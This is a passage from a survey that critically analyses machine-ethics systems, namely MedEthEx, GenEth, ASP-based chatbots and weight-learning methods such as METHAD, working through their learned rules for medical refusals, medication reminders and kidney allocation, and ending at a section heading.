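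The cancer case could not have been dropped instead. Without it, a program could learn a low-stakes clause with no minimum for nonmaleficence that still fit the other four cases. That clause would recommend accepting a less than fully autonomous refusal that would probably kill the patient if treatment would improve his quality of life only somewhat. The harm clause would recommend trying again to change the same patient's mind.

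### The verdicts on all 18 cases

Applying the four clauses to every combination of levels gives these verdicts, with the training cases in brackets:

| Harm that treatment would prevent | Improvement in quality of life | Fully autonomous refusal | Less than fully autonomous refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept | Accept |
| None | Some | Accept | Accept (virus) |
| None | Large | Accept | Try again (growth on the face) |
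| Some | None | Accept | Try again |
| Some | Some | Accept | Try again (cancer) |
| Some | Large | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | None | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | Some | Accept | Try again |
| Severe | Large | Accept (religious belief) | Try again (irrational fear) |

The rule recommends accepting the refusal in 11 cases and trying again in seven. It never recommends both actions or neither.

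Anderson and colleagues emphasise that four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the other 14. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 12 of the 14 follow from the training cases without a learning program, given only the common-sense assumption that strengthening the reasons for an action cannot make it worse. The religious patient's case settles the other eight fully autonomous refusals, since less is at stake in each. The virus case settles the refusal of a treatment that would do no good. The cancer case settles three cases in which the patient has more to lose.

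In the two remaining cases, a patient whose decision is less than fully autonomous refuses a treatment that would prevent harm but would not improve their quality of life. An example might be a blood thinner that lowers the risk of a stroke but doesn't make the patient feel better. The harm clause recommends trying again in both cases. This seems right, but the training cases don't imply it.

Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The principle treats the duties unequally, because any harm justifies another attempt but only a large loss of benefit does. Yet a rule that treats them equally also fits all five training cases. This rule scores the preventable harm and the possible benefit as 0, 1 or 2 each, and calls for another attempt with a less than fully autonomous patient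 if the total is at least 2. The virus scores 1, the cancer and the facial growth each score 2, and the untreated infection scores 4, so the rule gives the correct verdict in every case.

The equal-weight rule differs from MedEthEx's rule in only one of the 18 cases, where the patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit. Anderson and colleagues count MedEthEx's answer to this case as correct, and they may well be right. But the support for Ross comes from their verdict and from the program's bias toward clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, since the training cases alone don't favor either rule.

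### Applying the rule to other dilemmas

Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the rule worked in other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and later reused it in a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. In a new dilemma, the differentials may take values that never occur in the surgeon's dilemma. For the surgeon, accepting a refusal always does better on autonomy and never does better on the other two duties when anything is at stake, but in another dilemma one action might be better on all three.

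An ethical rule ought to prefer such an action. Suppose that a nurse can deliver bad news in two ways, and the first is better by one point on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. With the conference paper's favors conditions, no clause makes the first way preferable:

- The full-autonomy clause requires a lead of 3 on autonomy, and the lead is only 1.
- The low-stakes clause requires nonmaleficence and beneficence to be level or to favour the other action, and both favour this one.
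- The harm clause requires autonomy to be level or to favour the other action, and it favours this one.
- The large-benefit clause requires a lead of 3 on beneficence, and the lead is only 1.

The first way of delivering the news does not count as preferable, partly because it leads on autonomy. If it were level on autonomy, the harm clause would apply and make it preferable. An option that leads by 2 on every duty also fails to count as preferable, for the same reason.

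The minimums in the magazine article fix this problem, because the harm clause now accepts any autonomy differential of −2 or more, but they create another. The worse way of delivering the news has a differential of −1 on every duty, which satisfies the low-stakes clause, so each way supersedes the other and the rule recommends both. The rule also makes an action preferable to another action with the same duty levels.

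Such contradictions are common outside the surgeon's dilemma. Three differentials that each run from −4 to +4 give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. Excluding the one in which every differential is 0, these form 364 pairs, where both combinations in a pair describe the same choice with the two actions swapped. Checking all 364 pairs against the published clauses shows that each action supersedes the other in 75 of them, about a fifth. In the other 289, the rule prefers exactly one action.

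None of these contradictions affects advice about refusals of treatment, which is what MedEthEx was for. But they show that a rule can be consistent with every training example and still contradict itself on other cases. The program had negative examples only for the cases it was given, and its background knowledge did not include the constraint that two actions cannot each be preferable to the other. Adding that constraint would be easy and would force the program to narrow the low-stakes clause.

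### Wrong labels

MedEthEx requires its rule to be complete and consistent, so the rule must reproduce every label. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) points out that this requirement makes ILP susceptible to noise (errors in the training data). If two cases have the same levels but opposite labels, the researchers will notice that something is wrong. A single wrong label can be harder to detect, because the program may find a rule that fits it.

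In the case of the man with the growth on his face, the doctor thinks that depression is behind the refusal, but another ethicist might see a man who has accepted his appearance and is tired of doctors who treat it as a problem. If this ethicist kept the same levels but changed the verdict to "accept", the program could drop the large-benefit clause and learn that a health worker should challenge a less than fully autonomous decision only if it involves harm. This rule is shorter than the original and fits all the labels. One person's verdict on one patient therefore determines whether the loss of a large benefit can by itself justify another attempt.

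A readable rule offers some protection because an ethicist who saw the shorter rule might object that it ignores quality of life, and could trace the problem to the case responsible. This would be harder with a neural network.

Newer ILP programs can also tolerate mistakes in their examples. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (ILASP) can attach a penalty to each example, which a rule incurs if it fails to cover that example. FastLAS, a related system, handles noisy examples by minimising the total penalty, according to *Inductive Learning of Declarative Domain-Specific Heuristics for ASP* (2023). If nine ethicists wanted to accept a refusal and one wanted to try again, such a program could learn a rule that matches the nine judgments and incurs the penalty for the tenth.

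Penalties would not have helped MedEthEx much, because it had only one verdict for each case. The large-benefit clause is needed for only one of the 18 cases, the man with the growth. A program that balanced penalties against the length of the rule might treat his case as an error and drop the clause, even if the verdict was right. It would need several independent verdicts on the same type of case to tell a mistake from an exception.

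### Combining ILP with answer set programming

Later researchers have combined ILP with answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming suited to rules with exceptions. An ASP rule can have a condition of the form "not B", which holds as long as B can safely be assumed false. For example, a hospital could write a rule that staff should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment if there is no evidence that she has misunderstood the risks. The program would reach that conclusion by default and withdraw it if such evidence appeared. ASP also allows constraints, which forbid certain statements from being true together. A constraint could prevent MedEthEx's rule from making each of two actions preferable to the other.

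*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applies the combination to a customer service chatbot. Companies' codes of ethics require honesty but rarely specify what counts as dishonest in a particular conversation. A trainer types in customers' questions and the chatbot's answers, and judges whether each answer is unethical. The program translates the conversation into ASP, and an ILP tool called ILED revises the rules after each case.

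Their worked example resembles the early steps of MedEthEx:

1. The chatbot tells a customer that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence, and the trainer judges this unethical. The program's first rule is that every answer is unethical.
2. The trainer approves an answer that does have supporting evidence. The program narrows the rule to answers without such evidence.
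3. The chatbot tells a customer that she will become fat without the product. The trainer judges this unethical, and the program records that it exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief.
4. The trainer approves an answer that appeals to emotions but spreads no false belief. The program adds a second rule, that answers spreading false beliefs are unethical.

The program learns from the fourth case which feature of the third was objectionable. The religious patient's case has the same role in MedEthEx, since it differs from the frightened patient's in one respect and has the opposite verdict. Well-chosen pairs like these let ILP learn from so few examples, but someone has to know which features to contrast.

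Dyoub and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations for later. Their system's explanations are more useful than MedEthEx's because its conditions describe what is wrong with an answer, such as "spreads a false belief", whereas MedEthEx gives a number, such as a differential of −2. However, the system's rules have no degrees, so a slight exaggeration and a dangerous lie about a medicine count as equally unethical.

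ILASP can learn preferences more directly. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) describes ILASP's ordering examples, which specify that one outcome is better than another, much as `supersedes` does for actions. From these, ILASP learns weak constraints, which a solution may violate for a penalty. Weak constraints suit prima facie duties well because an overridden duty still carries weight. In a related application, *XAI-LAW* (2026) uses ASP and ILASP to model and learn legal decisions.

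Medical ethics has been slower to adopt these tools. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) includes a case study of a patient dilemma, using rules in which statements can be true to a degree. It also proposes automatic checks for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. MedEthEx's rule needed this kind of checking before anyone applied it to a new dilemma. The design allows the program to learn its rules from data where data exist, but in the current version experts write them.

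## Finding the duties along with the rule in GenEth

MedEthEx learned how to balance three duties, but its designers had chosen the duties and their scales before they gave it any cases. Two of those designers, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, later built a program that starts with no duties and adds them as the cases require. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the program as a general ethical dilemma analyser, and the Andersons published a journal version in 2018. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then a series of cases with a verdict on each. Like MedEthEx, the program uses inductive logic programming to learn a principle that fits the verdicts.

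The MedEthEx cases of patients with the virus and with cancer showed that an annotator's description of a case can determine its verdict in advance. GenEth requires the ethicist to state a distinction when two verdicts depend on it and the data leave it out, but this doesn't remove the problem.

### Features, duties, cases and principles

Suppose a care robot reminds an elderly patient to take her medicine and she refuses. The robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or it can leave the matter there. GenEth represents a dilemma like this with four kinds of object:

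- A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. It has an integer value, which is positive if the feature is present in the action and negative if it is absent.
- A duty is an obligation to minimise or maximise one feature. An action's level on a duty to maximise equals the value of the feature. For a duty to minimise, the sign is reversed, so an action with a harm of 1 has a level of −1 on the duty to minimise harm.
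- A case compares two actions and consists of the duty differentials for the preferred one. Reversing their signs gives a negative case.
- A principle specifies when one action is ethically preferable to another. It consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on every duty differential.

In symbols, with m duties and n clauses, action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

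Here Δd₁ is the differential on the first duty, and v₁,₁ is its lower bound in the first clause. The table of minimums for MedEthEx's rule had the same form. A bound at the bottom of its range restricts nothing, so a statement of the principle in words can omit it.

GenEth represents an action only as a list of duty levels, with no separate entries for time or probability. Anderson and Anderson regard these as "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature without being features themselves. So whoever assigns the levels has to decide whether a small chance of severe pain counts as more or less harm than the certainty of mild pain.

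### Medication reminders, one case at a time

In *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson work through the robot's dilemma. In the first case, the patient will be harmed unless she takes the medicine at a particular time, and the verdict is to notify. The ethicist enters harm as a feature of not notifying. Since harm is present in the worse action, GenEth infers a duty to minimise it and prompts the ethicist to confirm this duty. Notifying then gets a level of +1 on the duty and not notifying gets −1, so the differential is +2 for the positive case and −2 for the negative one.

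The program starts from the most general principle, which sets the lower bound at −2 and therefore covers both cases. It then raises the bound one step to −1, which excludes the negative case, and stops there because it makes the principle no more specific than the cases require. But a differential of 0 also satisfies this bound, so if two actions are equally harmful, each counts as preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge this problem in a similar example with one duty. They fix it by adding ties as negative cases, which raises the bound to +1.

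In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the verdict is not to notify. The ethicist enters benefit as a feature. Because the preferred action lacks it, GenEth infers an absurd duty to minimise benefit. She rejects it, and the program switches to a duty to maximise benefit.

The preferred action now does worse on the only duty in the case. GenEth doesn't allow this, since an action can be preferable only if it does better on at least one duty. A wider scale for benefit wouldn't help, so the program prompts the ethicist for another feature, and she enters respect for the patient's autonomy. The program then returns her to the first case, where she decides that notifying goes against the patient's wishes too.

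The third case concerns a medicine that would make debilitating symptoms vanish. The verdict is to notify, but the levels are the same as in the second case, where the verdict was the opposite. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit, so that notifying scores +2 and not notifying scores −2. These are the resulting differentials for the preferred actions:

| What the medicine would do | Preferred action | Minimise harm | Maximise benefit | Respect autonomy |
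|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Make her a little more comfortable | Do not notify | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Remove debilitating symptoms | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these, GenEth learns a principle with three clauses, which set these lower bounds:

| Clause | Minimise harm | Maximise benefit | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | any | any |
| Large benefit | any | 3 | any |
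| Low stakes | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Apart from the names of the duties, these are three of MedEthEx's four clauses. The clause for fully autonomous refusals is missing because the ethicist never needed more than one degree of respect for autonomy. The robot would therefore notify the nurse about the man whose religion forbids antibiotics, although MedEthEx would accept his refusal. This is defensible because the nurse can still decide to respect his refusal.

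Anderson and Anderson treat the match with MedEthEx as a first validation of GenEth. The match shows that the dialogue can arrive at a suitable set of duties and scales. It is weak evidence that the program can find duties nobody has thought of, because whoever answered its questions probably knew which three duties the earlier system had used. The ethicist also supplied every feature. GenEth worked out whether to maximise or minimise each one, though it made a mistake about benefit, and, more usefully, it detected that something was missing.

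The fourth case goes beyond MedEthEx. The medicine would again bring only a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The verdict is to notify, because the nurse needs to know this. The existing duties have the same levels here as in the second case, so there is another contradiction. The ethicist decides that the missing feature is interaction, and GenEth adds a duty to maximise it. The final principle has a new clause that makes an action preferable if it leads by at least 1 on interaction. The low-stakes clause also gains a lower bound of −1 on interaction, so it no longer covers ignoring a patient who doesn't respond.

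### Resolving contradictions

GenEth treats two cases as contradictory if they have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, because if notifying is right for one patient and wrong for another, something about the patients or their circumstances must differ. The ethicist can express the difference by adding a feature or widening a scale, or she can change one of the verdicts.

GenEth comes closer to reflective equilibrium than MedEthEx did because it prompts the ethicist to reconsider and lets them change a verdict. But it does this only when two cases have exactly the same description. If the descriptions differ by one point on any duty, even for a poor reason, GenEth looks for a principle that fits both verdicts.

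The silent patient shows what the method can reveal. An ethicist who thought only about harm, benefit and autonomy might simply describe silence as a refusal. To resolve the contradiction, she has to explain why she would treat the two patients differently, and her answer also applies to other cases. If a patient doesn't respond to a reminder about a vitamin tablet that makes no difference to her health, the robot still notifies the nurse under the interaction clause. This seems right, because the silence is worrying whatever the tablet does.

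Another ethicist could have removed the contradiction without a new duty by arguing that a patient who hasn't answered hasn't expressed a wish, so notifying the nurse neither respects nor violates the patient's autonomy. If both actions have an autonomy level of 0, the fourth case no longer matches the second, and a principle with the original three duties can reproduce all four verdicts. But those duties would give the robot no reason to notify anyone about the silent patient with the vitamin tablet, so the interaction duty is better. GenEth would have accepted either description.

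This freedom creates a serious problem, because an ethicist who can always add features can make almost any set of verdicts consistent. Suppose she judges twenty cases by tossing a coin. For each case, she names a feature that no other case has and rates the action the coin selected higher on it. A clause that requires the preferred action to rate higher on this feature covers that case and none of the negative ones. Twenty such clauses reproduce every verdict, but the resulting principle is useless for any case that lacks those features. GenEth's requirement that the preferred action do better on at least one duty doesn't prevent this, because the new feature satisfies it.

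The published examples are less arbitrary, but they have many clauses for few verdicts. The medication principle has four clauses for four cases, and each clause covers exactly one case. In Anderson and Anderson's example about whether a car should take control from its driver, the principle has five clauses for six cases. Consistency with the training cases is therefore little evidence for either principle, since the ethicist added features and widened scales until the principle fit the cases.

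GenEth has some safeguards. Every feature has a name, so an ethicist who wanted the robot to report rude patients but not polite ones would have to enter rudeness as an ethically relevant feature, where a colleague could object to it. GenEth also links each clause to the cases behind it and shows the connections in a graph. If two ethicists disagree, they can use it to see whether they differ over which features matter, how far those features are present, or how much weight they carry.

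The best safeguard is to test a new feature on cases that played no part in its introduction, as with the vitamin tablet. GenEth helps a little by asking for certain cases, such as ones that contradict earlier cases or involve combinations of duties that the principle doesn't yet cover, but someone still has to judge them honestly. Each new duty may also require the ethicist to revisit her earlier cases, as autonomy did for the first one, which would be laborious with hundreds of cases.

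Ross would probably have liked the open list, because he thought nobody can dismiss any feature of an act in advance. But that view is also a reason to doubt that GenEth's dialogue ever reaches a natural end. Anderson and Anderson accept that the principle's verdicts on new cases are provisional.

### Whether a principle can rank several actions

So far the robot has had only two options. Anderson and Anderson also claim that a principle can define a transitive relation over a whole set of actions, so that a machine can sort its options from best to worst. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. They repeat the claim in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015). In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they do not use the word "transitive", but they write that the principle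 defines a "partial order", which is transitive by definition.

A short calculation, which none of these papers makes, shows that the three-clause medication principle does not define a transitive relation. Suppose the robot can wait, remind the patient again, or report her to the nurse, and that these actions have levels of +1, 0 and −1 on respect for autonomy. Suppose also that they are equal on harm and benefit. The harm and large-benefit clauses then never apply, so everything depends on the low-stakes clause, which requires an autonomy differential of at least −1:

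| Comparison | Autonomy differential | Does the principle count the first action as preferable? |
|---|---|---|
| Report, compared with remind | −1 | Yes |
| Remind, compared with wait | −1 | Yes |
| Report, compared with wait | −2 | No |

Under the principle, reporting is preferable to reminding, and reminding to waiting, but reporting is not preferable to waiting. All three reverse comparisons also hold, so reporting ties with reminding and reminding ties with waiting, but waiting is strictly preferable to reporting.

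This could affect what a robot does. If it starts with the list "report, remind, wait" and checks only neighbouring pairs, both pairs pass and the order doesn't change. Reporting stays at the top, even though it is the worst for autonomy and no better in any other way. If the robot starts with the opposite order, waiting ends up at the top.

The obvious repair is the one that Anderson and Anderson use for ties. Raising the autonomy bound in the low-stakes clause from −1 to +1 still fits the first three medication cases, and it ranks these three actions correctly. Unfortunately, it makes other sets of actions worse. Suppose that waiting, reminding and reporting also have benefit levels of −2, 0 and +2:

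- Waiting beats reminding, because it leads by 1 on autonomy and trails by only 2 on benefit.
- Reminding beats reporting for the same reason.
- Reporting beats waiting, because it leads by 4 on benefit, which is enough for the large-benefit clause.

Whichever option the robot picks, another is now better. This happens because the principle combines two reasonable verdicts, that a small benefit does not justify going against the patient's wishes and that a large one does. Two small benefits can add up to a large one, so an outcome can seem right even when each step toward it seems wrong.

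Ranking actions by a weighted total of their duty levels would avoid all this, because totals are just numbers and numbers are always transitive. Fixed weights could not reproduce the verdicts in MedEthEx's training cases, but they can here. Weights of 4 for harm, 3 for autonomy and 2 for benefit give the preferred action a positive total in each of the first three medication cases:

- Preventing harm: (2 × 4) − (2 × 3) = 2
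- A little more comfort: (2 × 3) − (2 × 2) = 2
- Removing debilitating symptoms: (4 × 2) − (2 × 3) = 2

A weight of 2 for interaction also fits the verdict on the silent patient, assuming interaction makes no difference in the other three cases. Fixed weights can reproduce the six driving verdicts too. So neither worked example needs clauses to fit its verdicts, although clauses are easier to explain and would give different advice in some new cases.

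This becomes important when a robot has to choose among many actions, which is how Anderson and Anderson want to use these principles in eldercare. If the robot has only two options and the principle clearly prefers one, none of this matters.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and Anderson and Anderson count the machine as passing if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though they don't specify how many.

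The name is slightly misleading, because the interrogator in Turing's test has to guess whether he is talking to a person or a machine, and nobody in this version does. Aharoni, Fernandes and Brady (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, stayed closer to the original by asking people to distinguish human moral evaluations from ones by GPT-4, a language model. Anderson and Anderson's version is more relevant to whether a principle is correct, since a machine could be easy to identify and still give the right answers.

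The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, which gave 140 answers. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123, or 88%.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Without this person's answers, the agreement rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The other four ethicists disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions, so their individual rates range from 75% to 89%. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose these four.

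Of the 28 questions, 17 came from the training cases. GenEth's principles have to reproduce the verdicts on those cases, so the system's answers to them don't test whether it can generalise. They do show whether outside ethicists share the project's verdicts, something the team had only asserted for MedEthEx. Only the other 11 questions test how well the principles extend to new cases. The overall figure of 88% combines both sets of questions.

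All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 of the 28 questions, and most of them agreed with it on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson emphasise that the majority always agreed, and conclude that there was a consensus on all 28. But on six questions that majority depended on the project's ethicist, who never disagreed with the system. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so six questions must have had two disagreements each and five must have had one. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly.

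This result is hard to reconcile with Anderson and Anderson's own policy that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. The independent ethicists split evenly on more than a fifth of the questions, which looks like genuine disagreement. A larger panel might have shown a clear majority, but four people are too few to tell.

Refusal of treatment was the most contested of the four domains. Anderson and Anderson point out that an autonomous system is unlikely to operate there because the decisions are so sensitive, and they find the clearer agreement in the other domains encouraging. Their point is reasonable for robots, but the disagreement is a problem for an adviser like MedEthEx, because the surgeon's dilemma is about refusal of treatment. The researchers had also started with medicine partly because they expected its ethicists to agree.

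The ethicists may have disagreed more about the descriptions of the cases than about the principles. Someone who reads about a patient with cancer who denies being ill might think the denial is a way of coping, and give the refusal a higher level for autonomy than the system did. Anderson and Anderson think that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the result. That would make sense in a test of the principle alone, because everyone would be judging the same facts. But a clinician has to work out the ethical features of a case for herself, and a test that points them out would overstate how often the whole procedure gives an answer that ethicists accept. Asking each ethicist for duty levels as well as a verdict would be more informative, because it would show where they disagreed.

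### Agreement with ethicists as evidence

In most applications of machine learning, researchers can eventually compare the system's answers with the facts. For example, they can use a biopsy to check a program's prediction about whether a tumour is malignant. Ethics has no comparable test, and the best check available is probably the careful judgement of people who have thought about the subject. If several ethicists independently reach the same verdict, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their agreement is some evidence that the verdict is correct. It also shows that the system hasn't merely learned one person's eccentric opinions, which is a danger when a single ethicist supplies the features, the levels and the verdicts.

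This independence is doubtful, however. Ethicists read the same books and learn from the same standard cases, so they may share the same mistakes. Suppose someone had built GenEth when medicine was more paternalistic, and trained it on the verdicts of experts who saw nothing wrong with overruling competent patients. Its answers might have matched those of a panel of such experts on every question, but its principle would still have been wrong by the standards Anderson and Anderson now apply.

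A similar worry applies to Turing's original test, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as a measure of how well a machine can find the known solution to a problem. Some of the most important work in ethics has shown that an accepted solution was mistaken. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* proposes a different Turing test for bioethics scholarship, based on whether an AI system can see the world as needing revision. GenEth would fail this test by design. It can reveal that two of an ethicist's verdicts conflict, but if all her verdicts are wrong and consistent with each other, it will learn a wrong principle.

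This objection is less damaging for a care robot than for a scholar. Nobody wants a medication-reminder robot to overturn the moral beliefs of its time, and getting one to agree closely with conscientious nurses and ethicists would be a considerable achievement. The experts would then have to revise their moral beliefs themselves and retrain the robot when they did.

Even perfect agreement about verdicts would not show that a principle is correct, because different principles can give the same verdicts. MedEthEx's rule and the equal-weight rule did so for all but one type of refusal. Agreement is even weaker evidence for GenEth's principles, because its test compared only two actions at a time. The medication principle's failure to rank three actions could not have affected anyone's answers, so asking more than five ethicists would not have made it easier to discover.

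## Learning weights instead of rules in METHAD

The simplest way to settle a conflict between duties is to give each duty a fixed weight, multiply the duty differentials by the weights and add up the results. An action is preferable if its total is positive. Fixed weights can reproduce the verdicts in GenEth's worked examples but not those in MedEthEx's, mainly because of the case where a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. In 2022 Meier and colleagues returned to weights with METHAD, which uses a small network of weights learned from cases. The network can do more than add up duties, but at first it failed on the same kind of refusal.

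### Why fixed weights cannot fit MedEthEx's cases

Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. In Case 2, the ethicists would accept the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic. The differentials for accepting are −4, −4 and +3, so the total is positive only if

3a > 4(n + b)

In Case 4, the ethicists would try again with the cancer patient. The differentials for trying again are +2, +2 and −2, which requires 2n + 2b > 2a, or

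n + b > a

Multiplying this by four gives 4(n + b) > 4a. Together with the condition from Case 2, this gives 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

The other cases rule out a negative weight for autonomy, which would be absurd anyway. The patient with the virus requires a > b, and the man with the growth on his face requires 2b > a. Together these give 2b > b, so b is positive, and a is too because it is greater than b. Therefore no weights, even negative ones, fit all five verdicts.

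The cause is that the religious patient stands to lose twice as much as the cancer patient on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, but his autonomy differential is only one and a half times as large. If the potential loss outweighs autonomy for the cancer patient, it must outweigh autonomy by even more for the religious patient. The ethicists, however, judged that it outweighs autonomy only for the cancer patient.

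### How the result depends on the scale

Anderson and colleagues conclude that assigning linear weights to the duties "isn't sufficiently expressive". This is true of their levels, but they chose those levels, including the differential of 3 for a fully autonomous refusal, without measurements to support them.

Suppose the differential were 8 instead, and everything else stayed the same. Weights of 1 for autonomy, 1.1 for nonmaleficence and 0.7 for beneficence would then reproduce all 18 of MedEthEx's verdicts. These are the totals for accepting the refusal, where a negative total means that the health worker should try again:

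| Harm that treatment would prevent | Improvement in quality of life | Fully autonomous refusal | Less than fully autonomous refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| None | Some | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| None | Large | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Some | None | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Some | Some | 4.4 | −1.6 |
| Some | Large | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Severe | None | 3.6 | −2.4 |
| Severe | Some | 2.2 | −3.8 |
| Severe | Large | 0.8 | −5.2 |

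Whether any weights can fit the verdicts depends on the ratio between the autonomy differentials for the two kinds of refusal. The ratio must be more than 2 for any weights to fit the five training cases, and more than 3 for them to fit all 18 verdicts. In MedEthEx it is 3 to 2, or 1.5.

A much smaller change would be to score the acceptance of a less than fully autonomous refusal as 0 for autonomy instead of +1, since an annotator could reasonably think that it neither satisfies nor violates the duty. The differentials would then be 3 and 1. Weights of 1 for autonomy and 0.3 for each of the other duties would fit all five training cases and 17 of the 18 verdicts. The exception is the patient who would avoid some harm but gain no other benefit, which is also the only case where MedEthEx's rule differs from the equal-weight rule.

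So the proof is about a particular set of numbers, and gives little reason to think ethics in general needs rules instead of weights. But it is slightly worrying that the weights fit because MedEthEx's scale only has two levels of harm. The greatest possible loss counts for 7.2 against accepting, just under the 8 in favour. If someone added a third level, for an especially terrible death, the total for accepting a fully autonomous refusal could fall to −1.4. The surgeon would then go back to a patient whose decision he ought to respect. MedEthEx's clause for fully autonomous refusals sets no limit on harm, so a new level wouldn't affect it.

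### Asking people for their weights

Someone still has to choose the weights, and one way is to ask people how much each principle matters to them. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) did this with 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland. She separated truth-telling and confidentiality from autonomy, which gave her six principles and 15 pairs. For each pair, the students chose the more important principle and rated how much more important it was, on a scale up to 9. Page then used the Analytic Hierarchy Process to turn each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1.

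On average, students gave nonmaleficence a weight of 0.25. They gave autonomy, justice and confidentiality 0.16 each, beneficence 0.15 and truth-telling 0.12. Individual weights varied widely, and one student gave confidentiality 0.47 and nonmaleficence 0.07.

The students also judged four scenarios, which concerned IVF, a doctor's right to confidentiality when he might endanger patients, a patient's wish to end her life, and a blood transfusion for a child whose parents are Jehovah's Witnesses. They rated how ethical an action was in each scenario and whether they would do the same. If people decide by weighing principles, students who give autonomy a high weight should judge the end-of-life scenario differently from those who give it a low weight. Page found no such relationship. None of the 24 correlations between weights and ethical judgements was significant, and the largest was −0.17.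 Page also found no relationship between the weights and what students would do themselves.

The weights may have been poor measurements. In Page's example, one student rated nonmaleficence as equal in importance to both autonomy and beneficence, yet rated autonomy as seven times as important as beneficence. The students averaged 0.32 on the usual index of inconsistency, where the recommended maximum is 0.10. The weights also varied little between most students, which makes correlations harder to find, and a sample of 94 could easily miss a weak correlation.

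Even good weights might have failed this test, because Page measured how much the students valued each principle in general, but not how far they thought each action satisfied it. Two students who value beneficence equally can disagree about whether a transfusion against the parents' wishes is good for the child. Page suggests that the details of a situation may also change the weights themselves, which is close to what Ross believed. Her results are a good reason not to build a clinical adviser from people's answers to abstract questions, though they don't show that the students ignored the principles.

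### Inferring weights from choices about kidneys

Researchers can ask people to choose between cases, rather than ask them abstract questions, and then work out which weights would explain the choices. They have often used this method for kidney allocation. Kidney allocation raises questions of justice between patients, which MedEthEx and METHAD leave out, but the method is the same for any set of considerations.

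In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible. Committees choose ad hoc weights that give some patients priority, and an algorithm uses these to decide who gets which kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the weights from people's judgements about which of two patients should receive a kidney (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 2020).

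The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores. Each type of patient gets a positive score, and the probability that people choose one type over another is the first type's score divided by the sum of both scores. If one type has a score of 3 and another has 1, people would be expected to choose the first three times out of four. The researchers looked for the scores that best matched the choices people made.

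The exchange used the scores only to break ties between matchings that were otherwise equally good, so people's moral views could never stop it from choosing an optimal matching. In a poster on the work, Freedman and colleagues report that the tie-breaking most affected "underdemanded" patients, who are hard to match because more people need the kind of kidney they need than the kind their donors offer. Because the order of the scores mattered but not the size of the differences between them, the method is less sensitive to the scale than a weighted total of duties would be.

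The method assumes that people have stable preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by training models on kidney allocation choices the same participants made in different sessions. The models made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people had changed how they decided. An algorithm could therefore give a patient lower priority because of the day someone answered the questions.

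In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about these decisions. They discussed which facts about patients mattered, chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. For example, someone might ignore a difference in age between two young patients but care about the same difference between two old ones. A model with one fixed weight per year of age can't represent this.

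Some participants gave patients points for each favourable fact, much like a weighted total. Others simplified the choice by ignoring most of the facts. Four changed opinions from earlier in the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, sometimes because they wanted to know more about the patients. Seventeen wanted AI used cautiously, with much human oversight, although 13 thought it could be useful.

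Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should reproduce the considered part of people's reasoning and leave out the noise. This is hard to do from choices alone. If a participant gives a kidney to the younger patient on Monday and the older one on Friday, the data don't show whether she made a careless mistake or thought of a better argument. Interviews can distinguish between the two, but people don't always explain their own decisions accurately, and 20 interviews cannot show how common each way of deciding is.

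METHAD avoids some of these problems because its labels come from textbooks and ethicists instead of members of the public. It still needs a model that can represent thresholds and exceptions.

### METHAD's network

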